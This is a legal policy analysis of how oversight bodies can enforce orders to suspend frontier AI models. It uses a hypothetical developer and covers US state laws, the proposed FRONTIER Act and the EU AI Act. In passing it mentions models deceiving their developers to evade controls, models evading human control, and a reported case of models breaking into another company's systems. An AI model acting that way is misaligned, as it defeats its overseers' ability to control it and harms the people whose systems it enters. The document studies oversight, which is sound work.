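# Enforceability of binding orders from a frontier AI oversight body

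## What makes a regulator's order binding

A binding order is a direction from an authority that the law requires a named party to obey. Regulators in older fields routinely issue such orders. An aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft, for example, and a food agency can force a recall. Several governments are considering a comparable power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few have already granted one. US laws on the subject mostly define these models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The power belongs to an oversight body, which is a public authority, or a private body licensed by one, that supervises the companies developing frontier models. If the oversight body finds a model dangerous, it may want the developer to withdraw the model, limit who can use it or repair its safeguards.

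In this hypothetical case, a company named Tarn sells access to a frontier model, Tarn-3, through its own website and through a cloud provider with data centres in several countries. Tarn's engineers also use the model in their own work. On Thursday, testers at the oversight body find that Tarn-3 gives serious help with making a biological weapon. With a little coaxing, it corrects the mistakes that would normally defeat an amateur. On Friday, the body orders Tarn to suspend the model within 24 hours, for both customers and staff, until the body approves new safeguards. Tarn's lawyers think the testers have overstated the danger, since much of the information is in textbooks. Each day offline would also cost Tarn several million dollars. Whether Tarn has to switch the model off by Saturday depends on five things.

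### Five things the order needs

The oversight body must have legal authority to issue the order. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, and those are usually narrower than its general mission. The power to demand Tarn's test results, or to fine the company for a late report, does not include the power to take its product off the market. If the statute covers only models offered to the public, the part of Friday's order about Tarn's own engineers has no legal basis.

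Next, someone must serve, or formally deliver, the order to a party within the law's reach. This is simple if Tarn has a local office, but harder if Tarn is foreign, or if the cloud provider holds its own copy of the model and the order does not name that provider. A regulator also cannot act against a model it does not know about. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield takes up this problem in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), which describes a national register of frontier models that she and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers would have to disclose to the government, in confidence, each model's size, its training data and what they know of its risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model's registration was valid. Suspending the registration would then work as an off-switch, because every law-abiding customer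 would also have to stop using the model. Hadfield concedes that this may require a technical means of checking a model's status continually, perhaps each time a customer's software calls the model, and leaves open how the check should work for models that a business runs internally.

A legislature can give a regulator authority to issue an order without creating a duty to obey it. For example, it may empower a body to investigate Tarn-3 and publish its conclusions without requiring Tarn to act on them. If the statute does create a duty, it must also specify when that duty begins. If the duty to shut down Tarn-3 begins only after a hearing, rather than when the order is served, the model may keep running for months.

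If Tarn still refuses, enforcing the order requires a court willing to compel compliance. Most regulators can only impose the penalties that statute gives them, so a company that keeps refusing ends up before a judge. The court must have jurisdiction, someone with the right to sue must bring the case, and the judge must find the order lawful. Enforcement can fail on any of these points even when the testers were right about the model.

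Finally, the oversight body must be able to check whether its order has been obeyed. Outsiders can see that Tarn's website is offline, but not whether its engineers are still running Tarn-3 on an internal server or whether the company has brought the same model back under another name with a few changes. Without rights of inspection, access to records or some technical test, the oversight body cannot show the court that Tarn has disobeyed, so the court cannot punish it.

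### The legal vocabulary

Friday's letter is a binding order only if some law obliges Tarn to comply. If the letter had only advised Tarn to suspend the model, it would have been a recommendation. Tarn could then have ignored it without breaking any law, although the company might have lost customers or goodwill.

A binding order is self-executing if Tarn must obey it once served, before any court has endorsed it. If an order instead has no force until a judge approves it, the oversight body has to win a lawsuit while Tarn-3 stays in use. The choice determines who bears the risk of delay and error. A self-executing order protects the public from the first day, but if the testers were wrong, Tarn loses a week or a month of income that it may never recover. Waiting for a judge lets Tarn keep its income while the public bears the risk.

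Tarn can itself ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether the order is lawful. Judges usually ask whether the body had the power it used, followed the required procedure and had adequate evidence. They do not normally repeat the tests and decide for themselves how dangerous Tarn-3 is. Tarn may still have to comply during the review, so its lawyers would also ask for a stay, a temporary pause of the order. A newer model may replace Tarn-3 within a year, so the ruling on the stay could matter more than the final judgment.

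In an enforcement action, the oversight body, or a government lawyer on its behalf, sues Tarn and asks the court to compel obedience or impose a penalty. If Tarn had kept the model running and waited for this lawsuit instead of seeking judicial review, it might argue in its defence that Friday's order was invalid from the start. This defence is called a collateral challenge. Legislatures often forbid it by giving the recipient of an order a short period to seek review and no later opportunity to contest the order's validity, since otherwise a developer could gain time by waiting to be sued.

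The statute determines which court hears these disputes. Ordinary courts have general jurisdiction, and if several of them can hear the case, Tarn will look for the one most likely to sympathise. A rule of exclusive jurisdiction removes that choice, for instance by requiring every dispute over a suspension order to go to one named court in the capital.

Contempt is the last step in enforcement. If the judge orders Tarn to suspend Tarn-3 and Tarn disobeys, it is defying the court as well as the regulator, and the judge can punish that with fines or imprisonment. Ignoring Friday's letter may have carried other penalties, but it was not contempt. How a regulator's order becomes a court order, and how quickly, therefore matters a great deal.

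### Who holds such a power in late 2026

Outside the United States and China, hardly anybody does. The evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026), a working paper on middle powers, meaning places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the primary texts of statutes, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills. They found 101 instruments that dealt with general-purpose AI and coded 382 provisions in them by subject, legal force and addressee. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

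Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The figures for institutions are more relevant to the Tarn case. The instruments named 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, including nine dedicated AI regulators. Five of those nine had no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart, and the German, Indian and Australian safety institutes. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European Union's could act on what it found. That body was the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

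The UK institute shows that a body can test models without having the authority to order changes to them. It examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and its testers might well discover the problem with Tarn-3. But as Schwab and colleagues note, it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot compel a developer to change one.

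About half of the 144 bodies had enforcement powers, but nearly all of those were older institutions such as ministries and financial supervisors. A banking supervisor might be able to make a bank stop using Tarn-3, but it has no authority over Tarn. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, only four had enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

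Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately, so these counts do not represent the world at large. They left out defence and national security, where some governments may have unpublished powers. They recorded what each body may do on paper, but not whether it has the staff to do it. A body that can only impose fines would presumably count as having "enforcement powers", so fewer than four bodies may be able to order a model off the market.

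Governments can, however, get more compliance in practice than their formal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that disregards the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, even though the guidance is not formally binding. A recommendation can have the same effect as an order when the recipient depends on the authority for something else. It is doubtful that this would hold for a developer with several million dollars a day at stake and no licence to lose.

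### The United States: voluntary review and state penalties

Federal review of frontier models before release is voluntary under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In *Oversight by Invitation*, published the next day, four lawyers at the firm Jones Walker explain that the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered" (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", a group that the order does not define. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the scheme lacks what the lawyers call "the ability to say no".

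Even this had been contentious, and an earlier draft with a window of up to 90 days fell through in May, a few hours before the signing ceremony. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report the objection that voluntary review could become licensing in all but name and slow American developers in their race with China. They grant that early access has drawbacks, including later releases for companies that take part and a classified benchmark that officials could use to favour some firms. They still judge early access worthwhile, and warn that without a settled process the government would improvise in a crisis and overreach.

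The executive order changes very little for Tarn. Tarn-3 is already on sale, so the period for review has passed, and Tarn could have declined the review anyway. The only part of the order that addresses private conduct directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Some of Tarn's customers could face prosecution, but this part of the order doesn't require Tarn to stop running the model.

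Three states have placed duties on developers that do not depend on consent. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025), and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three put their main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework setting out how they manage catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents. The California legislature declared that its intent was "to create more transparency" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

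| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No express bar; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
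| Fine an agency can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day, for filing failures | $1,000 a day, for filing failures |
| Official who can order a model stopped | None | None | None |

Nearly identical penalty clauses appear in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor, whistleblowers in California can bring a private lawsuit for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. That right concerns how a company treats its employees and gives nobody a claim against the model.

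An Attorney General can sue under these clauses only if a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident, departs from its own framework or, in Illinois, fails to have an audit. A model's being dangerous is not enough on its own. Tarn may not have an incident to report. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" means harm that has already happened, or certain failures such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the danger. Help with weapons that testers discover before anyone has used it fits none of the definitions.

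The ground about frameworks is more promising. If Tarn has promised in its framework to withdraw any model that gives this kind of help, keeping Tarn-3 online breaks the promise and the state can sue. The state would win money. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company large enough to fall under the law, and less than Tarn loses in one day offline. None of the clauses makes each further day a new violation. At the signing of the Illinois law, state Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" (Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*).

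New York's 2025 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), came closer to creating a power to stop a model. It let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction as well as penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. In 2026 the legislature replaced that version with the present one, which removes the injunction and cuts the penalties to a tenth of those amounts.

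The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) does forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but only if it has no current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can fine violators $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, after notice and a hearing. Illinois has the same rule and the same fine. The statement consists of the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Once Tarn has filed it and paid its share of the office's costs, the prohibition no longer applies, even if Tarn-3 turns out to be dangerous.

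The filing does help the state serve an order, because the state will know whom to contact and where. Illinois also provides a limited way to check compliance. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year and give it access to all the material the audit reasonably requires. The auditor reports on whether the company is following its framework and meeting its disclosure duties, but it cannot issue orders either.

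The New York office may make rules to implement the law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) mentions additional reporting and publication requirements. A court would probably not read this as giving the office the missing power of suspension. Other existing law offers a more plausible route. New York and Illinois both preserve remedies under it, so an Attorney General might ask a judge to halt Tarn-3 as a public nuisance, for example, or under consumer-protection law. The state would then have to prove its case from the beginning, with no order from an expert body for the judge to enforce.

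Proposals in Congress would fill the gap at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, includes an emergency order against frontier models. A broader plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to hold federal charters and would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Neither was law at the end of November 2026.

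## The emergency order in the proposed US FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop selling or using a frontier model before any court had reviewed the order. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists five co-sponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of the bill covers disclosure and auditing. The emergency order is in section 8, which fills about 16 of the 74 pages of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

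Suppose that the Act had been in force when the testers reported on Tarn-3, and that Friday's order came from the Secretary.

### What the Secretary must find

An emergency order requires a finding that the company's development, deployment or internal use of the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because internal use is included, the order could cover Tarn's own engineers as well as its customers.

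The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

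Tarn's argument about textbooks concerns this definition. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a recipe copied out of a textbook would not support an order. But the testers' main worry was that Tarn-3 corrects an amateur's mistakes. Each correction may be in print somewhere, but an amateur with a textbook would still have to work out which one applies to a failed experiment, so the Secretary probably has the stronger argument. Tarn might add that a rival's freely downloadable model gives the same help. The exclusion would not cover that help, because the rival's model is also a foundation model, so Tarn would have to rely on the words "not publicly available" in the main definition.

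The meaning of "imminent" is less certain. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats the phrase without indicating how soon the harm must be likely. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to be present but allows the disaster to be further off. A model that gives weapons help to anyone who coaxes it presents a risk today, even if nobody has yet asked, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. But elsewhere the bill treats imminent risks as a narrower class. A private assessor who finds a model's safeguards inadequate must refer the matter to the Secretary only if the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would probably conclude that Congress meant the word to exclude something, and Tarn would argue that it excludes a weakness that no customer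 has exploited.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary does not have to publish any methods, and if the department has published none, the assessment is not required. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but can go ahead even if the Under Secretary disagrees.

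### Whom and what the order reaches

Friday's letter would need some redrafting because it suspended Tarn-3 "until the body approves new safeguards", whereas an emergency order must state in advance the criteria for lifting it. The order must also describe any repair that could remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue it before a repair exists. The order can be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, or to cases where a particular safeguard is missing. This matters for the ban on internal use, because Tarn's staff could not test the new safeguards if the Secretary barred them from running the model for any purpose.

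The order binds Tarn, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of each, so Tarn could not escape it by selling the model to a sister company. It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them in the suspended activity. This would include the cloud provider from the Tarn case, but only once it has actual notice. The Secretary would do well to send it a copy, because section 8 requires publication only of final orders, not of the provisional order that comes first. The bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which read literally excludes a subsidiary that Tarn owns directly. This looks like a drafting slip, and the order would normally cover such a subsidiary anyway because it would be acting together with Tarn.

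If Tarn had released the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, thousands of people might be running their own copies. An emergency order could stop Tarn from distributing more, but it would not require people who had already downloaded the weights, and who have no dealings with Tarn, to delete them.

Section 8 guards fairly thoroughly against a company renaming a suspended model and changing it slightly. Unless the order provides otherwise, it automatically covers any model made by altering the original's weights. The bill's examples include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), merging with another model, pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model takes less computing power to run).

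The order also covers any later model trained "in substantial part" on the outputs, weights or internal representations of the suspended one. This rule is broad. Developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so an order against Tarn-3 might also stop work on Tarn-4, even though Tarn-4's safeguards could be good. The Secretary can write an exception into the order, but the exception is not automatic. The rule is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only derived models developed after the Secretary serves the order. If Tarn had trained a small copy on Tarn-3's outputs a month earlier, the order would not automatically cover the copy.

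### From a provisional to a final order

The Secretary must issue a provisional order before a final one. The provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the Secretary can issue it without waiting for a technical assessment.

Ordinarily, Tarn would get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before the provisional order. The bill sets no minimum period for these steps, so a few hours might be enough. The Secretary can skip them if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must serve a written explanation with the order and promptly give Tarn a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

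The order takes effect when served and must include a timeline for compliance. If Tarn takes all the time allowed to request a hearing, and the Secretary takes all the time allowed to decide, the case runs as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees, if the Secretary signed the order on day 0 |
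| 10 | Tarn asks for an expedited hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | The Secretary decides, on the last day allowed |
| 44 | Last safe day for a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 224 | A first renewal for the full 90 days lapses, unless the Secretary renews again |

The tightest part of the schedule is between days 40 and 45. When a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding on that request and while the provisional order is still in effect. That leaves less than a week to turn the hearing record into a written finding that can survive in court. Tarn could lengthen the gap slightly by applying early. If it applied on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 31, the provisional order would lapse on day 38, because a separate rule ends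 it seven days after the decision.

Missing these dates would have serious consequences, because the Secretary may not issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If an official miscounts and the first order lapses, Tarn can switch the model back on, and the same test results cannot justify a second order. The same applies if the Secretary forgets to renew a final order. New tests might supply the different facts, though Tarn would argue that they only confirmed what the department already knew. The rule protects developers from an indefinite series of six-week suspensions, but it also makes a clerical error potentially dangerous.

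At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary must give Tarn all the information behind the order, which would let its lawyers examine the testers' transcripts. This clause makes no exception for classified material, although the clause on notifying Congress allows a classified annex. A Secretary who had relied on intelligence about a terrorist group, for example, would have difficulty complying. A hearing officer may preside, but the Secretary, who suspended the model in the first place, chooses that officer and makes the final determination.

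If Tarn doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days have passed. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that date.

Tarn can also apply to have either kind of order lifted in whole or in part, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if Tarn has met the criteria stated in it, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This may be the quickest way back online for a company with a good engineering team, because a filter that reliably blocks the weapons help could take a week or two to build, and Tarn would not have to prove that the original order was wrong. If the first application fails, the Secretary can summarily reject a second one that offers little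 new.

### When a court can intervene

For up to 45 days, Tarn has almost no recourse in court. US courts normally review only an agency's "final" action, and under section 8 a provisional order is not final. The bill also denies every court jurisdiction to review, suspend or limit a provisional order before a final order exists. Once there is a final order, Tarn can challenge both together. If the provisional order lapses without a final order, section 8 offers no later opportunity to challenge it. At $4 million a day, 45 days offline would cost Tarn $180 million, and section 8 provides no compensation if the Secretary was wrong.

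The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Tarn could therefore argue on day 1 that Congress has no right to close the courts to a company for six weeks. The exception's wording would not cover a claim that the Secretary had singled out Tarn because its chief executive criticised the President. That claim would also raise a serious constitutional question, but about how the Secretary used the section rather than about the section itself. American judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has shut out constitutional claims altogether, so they might well stretch the exception to cover it.

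After a final order, Tarn can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline for a ruling, so a 90-day order might run out first. If the order is renewed, Tarn can challenge the renewal as a new final order. The judge decides whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual test for American agencies, and it is lenient towards a Secretary who has explained the decision and has some evidence for it.

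Filing the suit does not pause the order. A judge can ordinarily grant a temporary stay after briefly assessing each side's chances and the harm that waiting would do. But the text allows the court to stay a final order "only if" it finds the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Taken literally, this means Tarn would have to win its case before it could get temporary relief.

### Enforcement by the Attorney General

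If Tarn ignores the order, only the US Attorney General can sue, in the same Washington court; the Secretary cannot. State attorneys general may sue under the bill's disclosure and auditing sections, but they have no role in section 8. The Attorney General "may" bring an action but has no duty to do so. Both officials serve the President, so they are unlikely to disagree openly for long. But a President who disliked the Secretary's order could easily make it ineffective by having the Attorney General not sue, since nobody else could ask a judge to enforce it.

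Once the Attorney General shows that Tarn has violated the order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order requiring compliance. A plaintiff seeking an injunction must usually prove that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that money would not be an adequate remedy. Section 8 removes both requirements, although courts have not always taken similar commands in older statutes literally. If Tarn kept the model running after the court's order, it would risk contempt as well as the bill's own civil and criminal penalties.

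The bill expressly bars Tarn from contesting a final order's validity in this lawsuit. It has no equally explicit rule for provisional orders, but its ban on reviewing them probably has the same effect. In the first six weeks, a judge might therefore have to order Tarn to obey without being allowed to ask whether the Secretary had any evidence.

The sponsors paired this broad power with a limit on the rest of the government. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through Section 8. If a White House aide demanded that Tarn withdraw the model on that ground, the demand would be unenforceable and Tarn could sue. The clause is meant to prevent the sort of improvisation that Frazier and Rozenshtein expect in a crisis. It would not stop an official who gave a different reason, such as trade policy or the security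 of government purchasing.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

All of this applies only to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning. If Tarn-3 took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the Secretary could not suspend it under section 8, even if it could clearly explain how to make a biological weapon.

Such cases could become more common as better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. A bill written for the most capable models could then miss several of them.

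The Commerce Department could not correct this by itself, because the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is odd, because the same passage directs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded after one of the reviews required every two years that 10²⁶ was far too high, they would have to ask Congress for an amendment.

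A threshold based on computing has some advantages. A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training it, and the number does not depend on anyone's opinion about danger. Raising the threshold over time would spare small companies as large training runs became cheap, which is presumably what the sponsors intended. But outsiders cannot easily check how much computing a model used, and the transparency reports that the bill requires need not state it. A Secretary who relied on an outside estimate could serve an order on Tarn and find out during the hearing that the Act did not apply.

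A Secretary may also fail to learn of the danger in time. The bill requires only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, to hire a licensed private assessor. If Tarn-3 were Tarn's only product and brought in $4 million a day, three years' revenue would come to about $4.4 billion. Tarn would then be subject to the emergency power without having to hire an assessor who might find a reason to use it. Staff could fill part of this gap, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

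### Danger that is not yet imminent

Critics object to how late the order can come, as well as to the threshold that determines which models it can reach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises the bill for what it would let officials see but complains that they could "still only act on large events". Under the bill, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm, including a model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls. After receiving a report of such deception, the Secretary would have no power to order anything unless the facts also showed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

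The auditing rules don't oblige a developer to make repairs either. An assessor can recommend repairs, and the developer must explain what it has done or intends to do about them. If Tarn promptly replied that it intended to do nothing, it would have met that duty.

Another part of the bill offers a partial remedy. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can seek an injunction to make them do so. If Tarn had promised in its framework to withdraw any model that gave help with weapons, a judge could order it to do so, whereas the three states' penalty clauses allow only monetary penalties. However, the judge could enforce only what Tarn had promised, and the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks might not include a promise to withdraw models.

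Section 8 lets one politician, the Secretary, close part of a business for six weeks with almost no access to a court. If an inadequate safeguard were enough to justify an order, the Secretary could use that power against nearly any developer, since no model's safeguards are perfect. It makes more sense to reserve section 8 for emergencies and add a milder order, with fuller review, for defects that can wait a few weeks.

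In a document of 19 November 2026, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such an order could require Tarn to repair its filters before the danger became imminent. The revisions would also set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The July text hardly provides for such an office. Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that a single line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary, who must then write the rules on safety frameworks and license the private assessors. An official with no established staff would struggle to check whether a developer's repair had worked.

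The document is a section-by-section outline, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had not yet released the full text. The important details are therefore still open, including whether a corrective order would be self-executing. If it were, it would work much like an emergency order with a lower standard of proof. The drafters will also have to reconcile it with section 8, which purports to be the exclusive means of dealing with imminent risks. Otherwise a developer could resist a corrective order by arguing that its model posed an imminent risk and so could be dealt with only under section 8. Neither that article nor *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions any change to the 10²⁶ threshold.

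### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record in early September showed no further step. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to vote on amendments in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If the Act is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

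Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead with the revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The revised bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, while the July version would bar states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Much of the industry wants a federal law to set a single national rule, so Trahan could lose Republican votes over this change.

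Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes. Both majorities are also well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose executive order rules out mandatory licensing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

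Other members of Congress would give the power to different officials or use it at a different stage. A bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine certain models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension. They could generally release those models only after following the agency's recommendations. Under that bill, the agency might have found Tarn-3's weakness before the model had any customers, but Tarn could release the model if the agency missed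 its deadline.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go furthest. Companies would have to renew their federal charters every ten years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, Broadband Breakfast reports. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

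Inspectors could order emergency shutdowns without waiting for a cabinet secretary to decide. The charter might do more than the shutdown power to make companies obey. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarn can compare the cost of a penalty with the income from keeping its model online, whereas a company that needs a charter could lose its whole business. Emirati banks follow their central bank's guidance for a similar reason, since they fear losing a licence. But renewal every ten years is a remote threat to a company that replaces its models annually, and Congress, voting on each large developer, could easily decide on grounds other than safety. Broadband Breakfast mentions no time limit on an inspector's shutdown and no procedure for contesting one, and most of section 8 deals with these two matters.

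## The European Commission's decisions on general-purpose AI models

The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, but the European Union already has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that lets a public authority act against a dangerous model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, request that a developer withdraw one from the market, and fine a developer that refuses. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

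The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a capacity to cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, the law presumes such high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A version of Tarn-3 trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the FRONTIER Act but well within these rules. Tarn would have until August 2027 to comply if it had released the model before 2 August 2025, so this example assumes a later release.

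### From an information request to a fine

Technical discussions with developers remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it may use its formal powers where discussions are not sufficient. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information. It first did so in August, sending requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin warns in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

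Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents do not show whether the company is complying or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can also issue an alert about a model by majority vote, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in more detail. Evaluators can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's employees. The Commission can also require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that switching off logs could conflict with the Act's cybersecurity duties.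 The Commission kept the power, but can use it only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Before its new powers began in August, the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesperson had warned that the Commission would secure access once it had those powers.

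If an evaluation goes badly, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company comply with its general duties, such as documentation; that it adopt safeguards, if the Commission's own evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk; and that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Strangely, the evaluation condition applies to safeguards but not to withdrawal. On a literal reading, the Commission would need more evidence to request a better filter for Tarn-3 than to request its removal from the market. A court would probably correct this by requiring a withdrawal to be proportionate to the danger, and the article already limits all measures to what is "necessary and appropriate".

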